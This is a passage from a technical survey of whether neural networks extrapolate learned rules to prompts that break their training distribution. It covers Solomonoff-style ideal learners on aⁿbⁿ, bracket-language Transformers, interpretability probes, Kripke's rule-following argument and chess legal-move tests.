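The starting weights matter less and less in this process. Sterkenburg (2026) shows in *Solomonoff induction* that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any explanation in it by at most the negative logarithm of that explanation's starting weight. If a 50-bit program describes the source correctly, the mixture loses at most 50 bits more than that program over the entire sequence, even if the sequence has a billion letters. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) shows that if the shortest description of the source has length s, the predictions are accurate to within about ε at most positions once the number of observations far exceeds s/ε².

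### Adapting the prior to impossible prompts

Solomonoff's mixture gives some probability to every sequence that a program can produce, so no prompt is out of distribution for it. It takes only one sequence as input, so to use it on a rule-breaking prompt, one would have to append the prompt to the training data. After thousands of correct aⁿbⁿ strings, the learner would treat `bbaab` as evidence that the source does not always follow the rules.

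Mészáros and colleagues use a story to explain why they wanted to keep training and testing separate. Bob has a language model that generated the training strings. Charlie takes a sequence from the model and changes it into one the model could never have produced. Alice has to predict how Bob's model would continue the changed sequence. She learns nothing new about the model from this prompt, because the strange part came from Charlie.

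Alice should therefore update the weights on the training set D alone. She also needs explanations that specify next-token probabilities after every prefix, including impossible ones, because the probabilities of whole strings leave those undefined. The resulting prediction is

p_R(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁, D) = Σᵢ α(pᵢ | D) pᵢ(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁…xₙ₋₁ is the prompt, xₙ is the next token, and α(pᵢ | D) is the weight of explanation pᵢ after training. This weight is proportional to 2^(−K(pᵢ)) pᵢ(D), the prior weight times the probability that the explanation gives to the training data. Dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1. (The published formula divides by the true probability of D instead, which leaves the ratios between the weights unchanged.)

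### Three programs and two prompts

Suppose the only candidates are three programs, A, B and C, which all fit aⁿbⁿ perfectly. A adds b's while the a's outnumber them, B works out a target length from the position of the first b, and C adds whichever letter there are fewer of. Suppose also that their lengths are 10, 12 and 13 bits. These lengths are invented, but C plausibly needs more instructions than A because it has to handle both letters.

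| Program | Length | Prior weight | Weight after training | Next step on `abaa` | Next step on `bbaab` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 bits | 1/1024 | 8/11 | add b | stop |
| B | 12 bits | 1/4096 | 2/11 | stop | stop |
| C | 13 bits | 1/8192 | 1/11 | add b | add a |

After `abaa`, the ideal learner gives b a probability of 9/11, or 82%. With greedy decoding, it produces the balanced string `abaabb`, so it extrapolates R1 on this prompt. After `bbaab`, it gives the end-of-sequence token a probability of 10/11, or 91%, so it breaks R1 by stopping there.

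More training data would not change these numbers. All three programs give every training string a probability of 1/128, so A remains eight times as heavy as C after one string or a trillion. In ordinary Solomonoff induction, a sequence that distinguished A from C would eventually lower the weight of the wrong one. Here the programs' predictions differ only after prompts that never occur in training. The same non-identifiability makes the test loss uninformative. Mészáros and colleagues accept that the ideal completion therefore depends on the prior, even with unlimited data.

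### What the ideal leaves open

The prior depends in turn on the choice of computer. On a machine with a built-in instruction for adding the scarcer letter, C might take only 8 bits while A and B still take 10 and 12. C's weight would then be 16/21, or 76%, and the ideal learner would complete `bbaab` correctly. Any universal computer can simulate any other, so switching machines changes complexities by at most a constant. This is the usual defence of the prior, but Sterkenburg points out that the constant can be as large as one likes if the string is fixed before the machine. With programs this short, the constant could easily exceed the difference between A and C.

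Sterkenburg also doubts that the preference for short programs explains why ordinary Solomonoff induction works. It works because every candidate explanation has some positive weight, and almost any other assignment of positive weights would also succeed eventually. That guarantee doesn't cover `bbaab`, where giving the right program positive weight isn't enough for the learner to favor it. The adapted version therefore depends entirely on the preference for short programs, so that preference needs its own justification.

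Nobody can run the ideal learner, even with unlimited computing power, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. For any computable predictor, one can construct a computable sequence that it predicts poorly, by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. Any usable version is an approximation, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that approximations can perform well on average but much worse on individual tasks. Mészáros and colleagues conjecture that a model trained to approximate their ideal would be better at rule extrapolation, but they leave this to future work.

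They also describe their argument about the order of learning as informal, and it is weak in one step, because the theory doesn't connect a network's training time to the amount of evidence it has seen. The ideal learner moves from simple explanations to complex ones as it sees more data. Suppose the last-letter predictor is 100 bits shorter than program A. The predictor needs about 14.9 bits to encode an average training string, against 7 for A, so its advantage would be gone after about 13 strings. The Transformer had access to all 128 strings from the first pass and still favoured R2 after 600 passes.

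Most importantly, a short program does not have to follow R1. If A is shorter than C, a preference for simplicity would favour A, a counter that only adds b's. This would fit the Transformer's average score on aⁿbⁿ, which is close to A's, but it would explain only limited success, not full rule extrapolation.

### An experiment with sampled programs

Huszár proposed a way to replace the invented lengths with measured ones. In *Solomonoff-like rule extrapolation in a simple programmin language*, he suggests choosing a minimal programming language such as Brainfuck, which has eight commands, and sampling programs that provably complete aⁿbⁿ correctly. Researchers would record the length of each program and the fraction of OOD prompts on which its output satisfies at least one of the two rules. He states two hypotheses:

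- Shorter programs extrapolate rules better.
- If each program's completions get a weight of 2^(−l), where l is its length, the mixture will resemble the predictions of a Transformer trained on aⁿbⁿ.

The three programs above show how the hypothesis about length could fail. On the 251 eight-letter OOD prompts, A would satisfy at least one rule on 65%, B on 29% and C on 100%, so C does best even though its invented length is the longest. Only a large sample of real programs could show whether shorter programs tend to extrapolate better or worse. The hypothesis about the mixture matters more for explaining networks, because it could hold even if the shortest programs extrapolate badly.

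No report of this experiment seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest work is Ozelim and Zenil (2026), *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*. They enumerated all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions for a machine related to Brainfuck and weighted them by length. This let them calculate exactly what the weighted mixture would predict from a few examples of a program's behaviour. They then gave language models the same examples without describing the machine.

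The models answered up to 92% of the questions correctly, but their probabilities were far from those of the mixture. Of the 46 model configurations that exposed their probabilities, 45 were further from the mixture than a predictor that chooses 0, 1 or "end" at random. Larger models were more accurate but no closer to the mixture. This is only indirect evidence against Huszár's second hypothesis, because the models had learned from ordinary text, not aⁿbⁿ, none of the prompts broke a training rule, and a different machine would have given a different mixture.

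The choice of machine affected the results even in this study. The tape starts filled with zeros, so short programs tend to output zeros, and the original mixture gave the first bit only a 28% chance of being 1. Ozelim and Zenil had to make the machine symmetric to remove this bias. An experiment on aⁿbⁿ would have the same problem if one letter were easier to write than the other.

### Do trained networks prefer simple rules?

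There is good evidence that Transformers are biased towards some kinds of simplicity, but not that they are biased towards short programs. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured simplicity as low sensitivity. They trained networks on inputs with some bits flipped at random, and labelled each with the correct answer for the original input. For one target function, a much less sensitive function predicted these labels about as well as the target did. Transformers moved towards the less sensitive function and failed to learn the target. LSTMs also failed, but because they overfitted the training data. When Peters and colleagues changed the training loss to reward sensitivity, Transformers could learn the target, but only if the reward was about the right strength.

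Parity has a very short program but the highest possible sensitivity, so low sensitivity and short program length are different kinds of simplicity. A learner that preferred short programs should learn the parity rules of bα and bⁿa²ᵐ easily, but the Transformer scored below chance on both. If simplicity explains what Transformers learn, it has to be measured by which computations are easy for a Transformer, not by program length on an arbitrary machine.

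Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. They started with a small recurrent network that predicts aⁿbⁿ perfectly and takes only 139 bits to describe, then let an evolutionary search modify it under different training objectives. A preference for short networks should have left it unchanged.

| Objective, besides fitting the data | Final size | Test loss above the optimum |
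|---|---|---|
| Short description of the network | 139 bits | 0.1% |
| Small absolute weights (L1) | 460 bits | 0.2% |
| Small squared weights (L2) | 600 bits | 11.4% |
| None, apart from a size limit | 430 bits | 13.0% |

Only the objective that explicitly rewarded a short description kept the network small. Ordinary gradient descent, which can't use that objective, also moved the weights away from the perfect solution. But when the search could change only the weights, every objective gave a test loss within 0.2% of the optimum on this language. On nested brackets, rewarding a short description cut the network from 579 to 327 bits but raised the test loss to 2% above the optimum. Abudy and colleagues tested only correct strings, so their results don't show whether the 139-bit network would balance `bbaab`.

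These results are hard to reconcile with *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), which argues that keeping the weights small is already a strong preference for short programs. Both may hold, because the argument concerns the smallest weights that could fit the data, and a search may end at different weights. Abudy and colleagues also point out that a small weight can hold a lot of information if it has many digits. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) develops description-length objectives for Transformers, which could be used to test whether an explicit preference for short programs improves rule extrapolation.

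A preference for simplicity can also depend on the training data. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) studied Transformers on sequences in which each token depends on either the previous token alone or the previous three. Networks trained on both kinds could identify the simpler kind from the sequence in their prompt. Networks trained only on the complex kind kept using statistics of the previous three tokens, even when the previous token alone was enough. Training on aⁿbⁿ resembles the second case, since every training string obeys both rules and the network is never trained on a language in which equal counts is the only rule. The number of layers and the penalty on large weights can also change which of two rules a network follows, so no single ranking of rules by simplicity is likely to predict every network's completions.

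## Does a network that passes hold the rule or a substitute for it?

One correct completion is weak evidence that a network has learned R1, because many procedures can equalize the counts in `bbaab` by adding a single a. For example, a program could take any string of odd length, add the opposite of its last letter and stop. It would turn `bbaab` into `bbaaba`, which is balanced, but `bbbab` into `bbbaba`, which has four b's and two a's. Even choosing each token at random from a, b and the end-of-sequence token would balance `bbaab` more than one time in nine.

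An abstract rule representation is an internal encoding of a rule that works independently of the examples and other rules the network learned it with. For R1, the network would need an internal quantity that tracks the difference between the two counts, regardless of the order of the letters. This quantity would also have to determine the next token, whichever letter is ahead. The one-sided counter that only adds b's meets the first condition but not the second.

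### Brackets that fit two rules

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (July 2025, since revised), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues studied substitutes by training 270 small Transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. A network could learn the task with either an equal-count rule or a nesting rule, because half of the training strings obeyed both rules and half obeyed neither.

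The 1,000 out-of-distribution test strings had equal counts but broke the nesting rule. A network that follows the equal-count rule therefore accepts all of them, and one that follows the nesting rule rejects all of them. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but the networks' answers on the test strings varied widely.

| Layers | Networks | Accepted every test string | Judged by the first symbol | Rejected at least 90% |
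|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 18 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 0 | 13 |

Li and colleagues conclude from clusters in the networks' answers that a network either follows a rule or doesn't. The counts only partly support this. The other 158 networks fit none of the last three columns, and only three of the 270 rejected every test string. Some of the 158 came close to one of the rules, but a network that rejects 70% of the test strings follows neither rule consistently.

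The 18 networks in the middle column accepted a test string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. This heuristic would be right only about 75% of the time on familiar strings, since it accepts half of the strings that break both rules. The networks scored at least 99% on those familiar strings, so they must have used something better there and relied on the heuristic only on OOD strings.

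Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on others. Two observations support this. Many one-layer networks that ended up with the equal-count rule had earlier judged the test strings by the first symbol. And the heuristic remained only in networks trained without weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights the network doesn't need. Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without this penalty, 18 kept the heuristic.

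Depth and weight decay had the largest effects on which rule a network followed. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, two-layer networks usually leaned towards it, and three-layer networks varied most. Weight decay shifted one- and three-layer networks towards the equal-count rule but two-layer networks towards the nesting rule. The number of attention heads per layer made no significant difference.

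Chance also affected the OOD score. Changing only the starting weights or the order of the training data often moved it by at least 10 points, and in the most extreme cases by more than 90. For comparison, every LSTM that Li and colleagues trained rejected more than 60% of the test strings, so none had learned the equal-count rule.

### Signs of a rule that don't implement it

Li and colleagues then tried to use a network's attention on familiar strings alone to predict which rule it would follow. They examined the attention from the end-of-sequence token, where the network gives its answer. A position violates the nesting rule if closing brackets outnumber opening ones at that point, as they do at the third position of `())(`. They called an attention head hierarchical if it separated violating positions from the others, by giving one kind consistently more attention, on at least 80% of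 the familiar strings that contained both kinds.

Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, a hierarchical head was a reliable sign that a network followed the nesting rule. Of the networks with such a head, 96% rejected most of the test strings. But only 68% of the networks that rejected most of the test strings had one, so the lack of a hierarchical head was weaker evidence that a network did not follow the rule.

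The next table compares how well this sign and other information predict whether a network belongs to the nesting cluster, tested on networks not used to fit the predictions. Each score is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen network from the cluster above a randomly chosen one from outside it, and 0.5 is chance.

| Information used | Randomly chosen networks | Networks with a new combination of depth and weight decay |
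|---|---|---|
| Whether the network has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of its attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Only its depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the training settings were familiar, knowing how the network had been trained was more useful than looking inside it. Looking inside helped most when the settings were new and predicted almost nothing on their own.

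A head that predicts the nesting rule doesn't necessarily help to apply it. To test this, Li and colleagues replaced all of a network's attention with equal attention to every position. In networks with heads that favoured violating positions on the test strings, the OOD score fell, as one would expect if those heads helped to apply the rule. But most hierarchical heads were sign-matching heads, which attended to violations if the final position was itself a violation, and to the other positions if it wasn't. Networks with sign-matching heads rejected more of the test strings after the replacement, so these heads had hindered the rule that they predicted.

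The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and OOD strings were only weakly correlated. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on OOD ones. A researcher who disabled these heads only on familiar strings could easily have concluded that they did nothing.

The researchers found a similar pattern in 79 larger Transformers, with about 19 million weights each, that turn English statements into questions. "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A network can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, because here they are the same word. In "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first auxiliary is "doesn't" but the main clause's is "does", and only moving "does" gives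 a grammatical question.

All 79 networks were perfect on familiar sentences, but on unfamiliar ones some mostly moved the first auxiliary and others mostly moved the main clause's, as the rule requires. In 59 of the networks, an early attention head concentrated on the main clause's auxiliary. Of these 59, 76% mostly followed the rule on unfamiliar sentences, and 85% of all the networks that mostly followed it had such a head. Yet disabling the heads changed the average score on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point. The heads may be a by-product of learning the rule, or other parts of the network may be able to compensate when they are disabled.

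### Treating prefixes alike

Another approach is to make the behavioural test stricter. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, puts two prefixes (beginnings of strings) in the same group if every continuation makes both valid or both invalid. A language is regular if and only if it has finitely many groups, and its smallest automaton has one state for each group. As *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, once two prefixes lead to the same state, their differences no longer affect which continuations are valid.

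In 2025, Laufer and Kleinberg, in *Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models*, turned this into a criterion for networks, with a measure they call Myhill–Nerode divergence. A network matches an automaton if it meets two conditions:

- After any two prefixes that lead to the same state, its predictions differ by at most a small amount ε.
- After any two prefixes that lead to different states, its probabilities for the continuations that the automaton treats differently are at least δ apart.

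The rule that a string must have an even number of a's gives a two-state example. Suppose one network follows this rule on all strings. A second network has learned it from the language bα, in which every string starts with b, and ignores the first letter when counting a's. The table shows invented probabilities of stopping after each prefix, as a simple stand-in for the full measure.

| Prefix | State | Follows the rule | Skips the first letter |
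|---|---|---|---|
| `b` | even | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| `baa` | even | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| `ba` | odd | 0 | 0 |
| `ab` | odd | 0 | 0.5 |
| `aab` | even | 0.5 | 0 |

The first network gives the same probability after prefixes in the same state and probabilities 0.5 apart after prefixes in different states, so it satisfies the criterion with ε = 0 and δ = 0.5. The second network matches the first on all prefixes that start with `b`, but it violates both conditions once `ab` is included. It gives probabilities 0.5 apart after `ba` and `ab`, although both are odd, and the same probability after `b` and `ab`, although `b` is even and `ab` is odd.

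An automaton for the whole language bα sends every prefix that starts with a to a single rejecting state, from which no continuation is valid, so we can't use it to determine how a network should continue `ab`. To test whether a network has learned the kept rule separately, we have to use the automaton for that rule alone and include prefixes that break the other one.

The same idea applies to R1 of aⁿbⁿ, although this rule has infinitely many groups, one for each difference between the counts. The prompts `b`, `abb` and `bbaab` each have one b too many, so a network with an abstract representation of R1 should allow the same continuations after all three. The published accuracies don't show whether the trained networks do this, because they are based on only one greedy completion per prompt. The first condition may be too strict here, because a network could follow R1 perfectly and still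 prefer longer completions after some prompts than after others.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, had already used the theorem to show that valid next tokens can be weak evidence that a network has learned the rules. In one of their examples, players drop disks into seven columns until every column is full, and a move is valid unless its column is already full. With 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a valid move in more than 99% of positions.

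"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" reports a real case in Transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. A network trained on shortest routes almost always gave a valid next turn, but it often failed to treat different routes to the same place alike, scoring 0.10 out of 1 on the paper's measure of this. When it was forced to take unexpected but legal turns at about 10% of steps, it completed fewer than one route in ten correctly.

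A network trained on random walks through the streets scored 0.50 on the same measure, yet it handled these detours almost perfectly. A network can therefore fall well short of the strict criterion and still be robust in practice. The random walks were also much more varied training data than the shortest routes, which may have made it harder for the network to rely on a narrow substitute for the rule.

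A finite substitute can also pass for a rule that needs infinitely many groups, as long as the tests stay within the substitute's limit. In *Counting as a minimal probe of language model reliability*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked more than 100 variants of large language models to count repeated symbols. The models counted reliably only up to limits far below the length of text they can accept, then began to guess. Dai and Fan conclude that the models use a limited set of internal states, like a person counting on their fingers.

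### Plus and quus

No finite set of tests can rule out every substitute for a rule, and one philosophical objection holds that no finite set of facts about how the rule has been used could either. Saul Kripke presented this objection in 1982 as an interpretation of Wittgenstein. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and you answer 125 when someone asks you for 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. All your past answers fit both functions, so the sceptic asks what makes 125 the right answer rather than 5.

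*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, October 2026) applied this to language models, with the training data as the model's finite history of use. Good results on new cases do not settle whether the model holds the rule, because the new cases only make the history longer. On aⁿbⁿ, a network could balance all 251 OOD prompts of eight letters and still fail on prompts of nine.

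Kripke's sceptical argument goes further than non-identifiability. Programs A, B and C all fit the training data for aⁿbⁿ, and a few more prompts can tell them apart. But the sceptic can always invent another program that fits those prompts as well.

Barman and colleagues reject several answers to the sceptic. One is that the model has a disposition to add, which would also cover numbers it has never seen. They reply that nothing in its past use shows that the disposition is for plus rather than quus. Another is that an inductive bias selects the right rule. They reply that a bias built in for one rule doesn't give a model a general ability to learn and follow rules. Kripke's own answer was that a community keeps a speaker to a rule by correcting mistakes. Barman and colleagues argue that a benchmark can't do this for a model, because it is only a fixed record of judgments about particular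 cases.

Experiments show that language models are far from applying familiar rules reliably. In one, researchers trained models to add numbers up to a certain length and tested them on longer ones.

| Model | Training | Longest numbers in training | Numbers up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | ordinary text | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
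| Llama-3.2-1B | with extra information about the numbers | 15 digits | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | ordinary text | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | with markers that align the digits | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

The extra information changed what Llama represented internally. A simple classifier could predict the last digit of the sum from the model's activations 84.8% of the time, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training and 10% by guessing. But Llama's accuracy on the longest additions stayed close to zero. The classifier used only numbers below 1,000, so we can't tell whether the information was still available for longer ones. Even so, these results show that finding information about the right answer in a model's activations is not enough to conclude that the model has a general procedure.

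In another experiment, Barman and colleagues gave models an explicit rule for adding two numbers column by column and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B, the best model, got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but wrote the steps correctly for only 24 of those. With 35 digits, it got 39 right. The models also had to derive a formula from a word problem and apply it to another problem with the same structure. Qwen3-32B wrote the correct formula for 191 of 214 problems. It got 181 of these 191 right with ordinary numbers, but only 90 with much larger or more precise ones.

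These results are stronger evidence that models execute rules unreliably than they are for the philosophical argument. A model that gets the sum right without following the prescribed steps may have used another correct method. People make mistakes in long additions without meaning quus, and even perfect scores would not have answered the sceptic. Barman and colleagues also acknowledge that longer numbers test how a model represents digits as well as whether it can add.

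The best reply is that the objection applies equally to people and pocket calculators, so it gives no reason to think that a particular network uses a substitute. We also want to know something narrower, namely which procedure produces the network's completions for a specified range of prompts and whether that procedure depends on R2.

Internal evidence can help because a network is a finite mechanism. A network that computed quus would need something in its weights that made it treat large numbers differently. Suppose researchers found a component that tracks the difference between the counts, and that changing its value changed the next letter as R1 requires, on prompts with the letters in any order. A substitute could then produce wrong completions only if another component determined the next letter on other prompts, and researchers could look for one. Kripke's sceptic would reply that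 "tracks the difference" is only one description that fits a finite set of measurements. The same is true of every claim in engineering, and we still have good reasons to prefer some descriptions to others.

Such a takeover can happen in practice, since 18 of the bracket networks switched to classifying OOD strings by their first symbol. The internal evidence therefore has to come from rule-breaking prompts as well as familiar ones.

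### Recovering the formula a network uses

In November 2026, Chen, Liu and colleagues collected evidence of this kind in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*. They trained Transformers on number sequences in which a fixed formula determines each number from the ones before it. The arithmetic is modulo 127, so results wrap around to 0 after 126.

One formula adds the last three numbers to get the next, as in 1, 2, 4, 7, 13, 24. From the fifth number onwards, every such sequence also obeys a shortcut: double the last number and subtract the one four places before the new number. The 24, for instance, is 2 × 13 − 2. The shortcut needs only two earlier numbers instead of three. Because both formulas give the same answers on valid sequences from the fifth number onwards, accuracy on those sequences can't show which one a network is using there.

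Invalid sequences can show whether a network uses the original formula or the shortcut. After 5, 1, 9, 2, the original formula gives 1 + 9 + 2 = 12, while the shortcut gives 2 × 2 − 5 = −1, which is 126 modulo 127. Chen and colleagues gave the networks random numbers and fitted formulas to their predictions. When a shortcut became available early in the sequence, a network typically used the original formula for at most the first few numbers, then switched to the shortcut. When they made the first prediction count 40 times as much in the training loss, a network used the original formula throughout. So the training objective can affect whether a network learns a rule or a substitute, even when the two agree on almost every training prediction.

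The researchers also trained networks on two formulas at once, with no indication of which one had generated each sequence. One formula adds the last two numbers, and the other adds twice the last number to three times the one before it. In two-layer networks, a simple classifier could identify the formula from second-layer activations with about 98% accuracy. It did no better than chance with first-layer activations or with activations from one-layer networks.

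They then prompted five of these networks with six random numbers followed by two that obeyed one of the formulas. The beginning of the sequence broke the formula, but the last four numbers were enough to identify it. The networks continued the sequence correctly at least 98% of the time. One had only a single layer and did as well as the others. A network can therefore apply the right formula to a broken sequence even though a simple classifier can't find that formula in its activations.

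In a third experiment, a label before each number told the network which formula to use. Chen and colleagues replaced all the numbers with random ones and checked whether the networks still applied the formula to the last two. Four networks trained on complete sequences did so every time, as did two of four trained with some numbers hidden. The other two applied the simple addition formula in only 29% and 59% of cases. Networks trained with hidden numbers had to learn to predict from earlier parts of the sequence, and the two that failed apparently still did so when nothing was hidden.

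## Does a chess network make legal moves on boards it could never have seen?

Chess has many more rules than the artificial languages, which had two each, and whether a move is legal can depend on pieces at opposite ends of the board. In October 2025, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár published a test of rule extrapolation on chess. They deleted certain kinds of position from a large collection, trained a Transformer with 270 million weights on the rest, and checked whether it made legal moves in the deleted kinds. It nearly always did, although some of the test sets are easier than they look.

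The study appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026 as *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*. The 2025 abstract presented the results as strong rule extrapolation, and therefore as evidence of compositional generalisation. The ICML abstract instead describes "robust rule-based reasoning" and calls the network's strategic reasoning "more limited". An earlier version for the ICLR conference, *Out-of-Distribution Study of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, already used this wording. The detailed figures date from October 2025.

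### One board in, one move out

The network design and the data came from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024). Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess, extracted every distinct position, and used Stockfish, a very strong chess program, to find the best move in each one. Stockfish searches through possible continuations of the game. The network must predict Stockfish's choice directly from the position, without searching.

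The prompt describes one board in 77 tokens. It lists what stands on each of the 64 squares, whose turn it is, and a few facts that the squares don't show, such as whether a player may still castle. The completion is a single token that stands for one of 1,968 possible moves, such as `e2e4`, which moves the piece on e2 to e4. Mészáros and colleagues again used greedy decoding, taking the most probable move each time. The score for aⁿbⁿ left out unfinished answers, but here every completion is one token long, so there are none to leave out.

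The network trains only on Stockfish's best moves, which are all legal. It never receives a list of the legal moves or an example of an illegal one, but it can reduce its loss a lot by learning which moves are legal. Spreading probability evenly over all 1,968 moves gives a loss of log 1968, or about 7.6 per board. Spreading it evenly over only the legal moves, roughly 30 on an average board, gives about 3.4. Legality therefore has a much stronger training signal than parity had in bα, where ignoring the rule added 0.69 to the loss per string of up to 256 letters.

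A network can become good at chess without learning which moves are legal. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* compared a network that imitates the best move with one that estimates how good each legal move is. When a program restricted both to legal moves, the estimating network played better. Without that restriction, the imitating network chose a legal move on 99.5% to 100% of boards, depending on the set, and the estimating network on only 0% to 10.5%. The estimating network was never trained on illegal moves, so its estimates for them were arbitrary.

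### Which rule does the board break?

A pawn that reaches the far side of the board is promoted to another piece, usually a queen, so a player can end up with two queens. Each player starts with one bishop on light squares and one on dark squares, and because bishops move diagonally, they always stay on squares of the same colour. Promotion can give a player two bishops on the same colour.

Mészáros and colleagues removed all boards with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops from the training data. This deleted only about 0.4% of the boards, leaving 525.4 million of 527.6 million. But a board with two white queens now has a probability of exactly zero under the training distribution, just as `bbaab` does under aⁿbⁿ.

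The broken rule (R2) restricts which boards can occur. The researchers created this regularity by deleting data, and real chess has no such rule. The kept rule (R1) is that the next move must be legal, and the network can obey it fully on every test board. A second queen doesn't interfere with legal movement, whereas in aⁿbⁿ both rules apply to the same string, and a prompt that violates one can interfere with satisfying the other.

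The rules of chess also determine which moves are correct on the new boards, since a second queen moves like the first. But the training data are consistent with other rules for those boards, so non-identifiability applies here too, and the network's moves depend on its inductive bias.

Some test sets differ more from the training data. One uses Chess960, a variant in which the pieces behind the pawns start in one of 960 arrangements, including the standard one. Another consists of artificial boards crowded with knights and rooks, which the researchers designed to find the network's limits.

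| Test boards | Legal-move accuracy |
|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles and test positions | 100% |
| Puzzles on boards of the deleted kinds | 99.6% |
| Boards with extra pieces | 97.2% |
| Boards with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.45% |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% |

The Chess960 set has 959 boards and the others have 1,000 each. With samples this size, the difference between 97.2% and 97.6% is within sampling error, but the drop to 90.2% is too large to be chance.

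Mészáros and colleagues report no score for random moves. A move picked at random from the 1,968 moves would be legal about 1.5% of the time on a board with 30 legal moves, and about 5% of the time on a board with 100. All the scores in the table are far above 5%.

As with the formal languages, the random baseline is weak. A fairer comparison is a player that knows which pieces are its own and how each type moves, but ignores what stands in the way. In the standard starting position, White has 104 such moves, excluding castling, and 20 of them are legal. Choosing among them at random would give a legal move 19% of the time, so a score above 90% requires much more than knowing how the pieces move.

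### A fixed reply passes the Chess960 test

The Chess960 starting positions are an exception, because a program that always played `d2d4` would score 100%, more than the network, without using the board position. This move advances a central pawn two squares. It is legal in every starting position because White moves first and all the pawns stand where they do in standard chess, with empty squares in front of them.

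The network mostly did something similar. Mészáros and colleagues list its moves, including `d2d4` on 360 boards and `c2c4` on 335. The list contains 851 pawn moves and 74 knight moves. The total of 925 matches the number of legal moves implied by the 96.45% score, so the network's moves on the 34 missing boards were presumably illegal.

If so, the legality of the network's move depended on the new arrangement on only 108 boards, and 74 of those moves (69%) were legal, which is much less impressive than 96.45%. The study doesn't list the 34 illegal moves. They may have been familiar knight moves, such as `g1f3`, on boards where the knight had started on a different square.

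### Pins and boards with few legal moves

Some rules depend on more than the piece being moved. A piece is pinned if it stands between its own king and an enemy queen, rook or bishop, so that moving it off that line would expose the king. Such a move is illegal even if the piece could normally make it. To avoid it, the network has to combine the positions of at least three pieces.

Of the 1,000 puzzles on boards of the deleted kinds, 342 had a pinned piece. The network moved a pinned piece illegally in four of them, and these were its only illegal moves in the whole set. In one of the four, Black's queen on d5 shielded the black king from White's queen on b3. The network moved the black queen to g2, which would have been checkmate if it had not left Black's own king in check.

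The other 338 boards don't all show that the network recognises pins, since it could have moved a different piece. If pins rule out one in ten of the moves that would otherwise be legal on these boards, a network that ignored pins and was equally likely to choose any of those otherwise legal moves would fail on about 34 boards. Four failures suggest that the network takes pins into account, but a better test would use only positions in which the most tempting move is illegal because of a pin.

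Stronger evidence comes from the boards with extra pieces, in figures that the researchers collected for another purpose. They asked Stockfish for its three best moves on each of the 1,000 boards, but 181 boards had only one or two legal moves. This can happen when few moves would get the king out of check, or when a player has few pieces left and the king has almost no safe squares. The set with same-coloured bishops has 226 such boards.

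The network made 28 illegal moves in the first of these sets and 24 in the second. Even if all of these were on boards with only one or two legal moves, the network still found a legal move on 153 of the 181 such boards (85%) in the first set and 202 of the 226 (89%) in the second. Picking at random from all 1,968 moves would succeed on these boards about once in a thousand attempts. Always playing the same move, such as `d2d4`, would rarely succeed either, so these are probably the most convincing results in the study.

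These restricted boards also complicate the comparison with familiar positions, because only 35 of the 1,000 familiar test positions and 10 of the familiar puzzles had fewer than three legal moves. Part of the drop from 100% to about 97% may therefore come from the boards being harder rather than unfamiliar. A second network, trained on the complete data and tested on the same boards, would show how much of the drop comes from the deletion, but Mészáros and colleagues report no such control.

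### Legal moves and good moves

Mészáros and colleagues distinguish rule extrapolation, which only requires a legal move, from strategy adaptation, which requires a good one. Strategy adaptation is harder to judge because several moves can be about equally good. They compared the network's moves with Stockfish's and also had the network play complete games.

On the puzzles, the network did nearly as well on the kinds of board deleted from its training data as on familiar ones. It chose Stockfish's top move in about 68% of the unfamiliar puzzles and found the whole winning sequence in 54.7% of them, compared with 58.8% of the familiar ones. The puzzles usually have one clear answer, because Lichess selects positions in which any other move would be considerably worse. On the other boards with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops, the network agreed with Stockfish much less often, though still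 more than 30% of the time. On the boards crowded with knights and rooks, it did not adapt its strategy at all.

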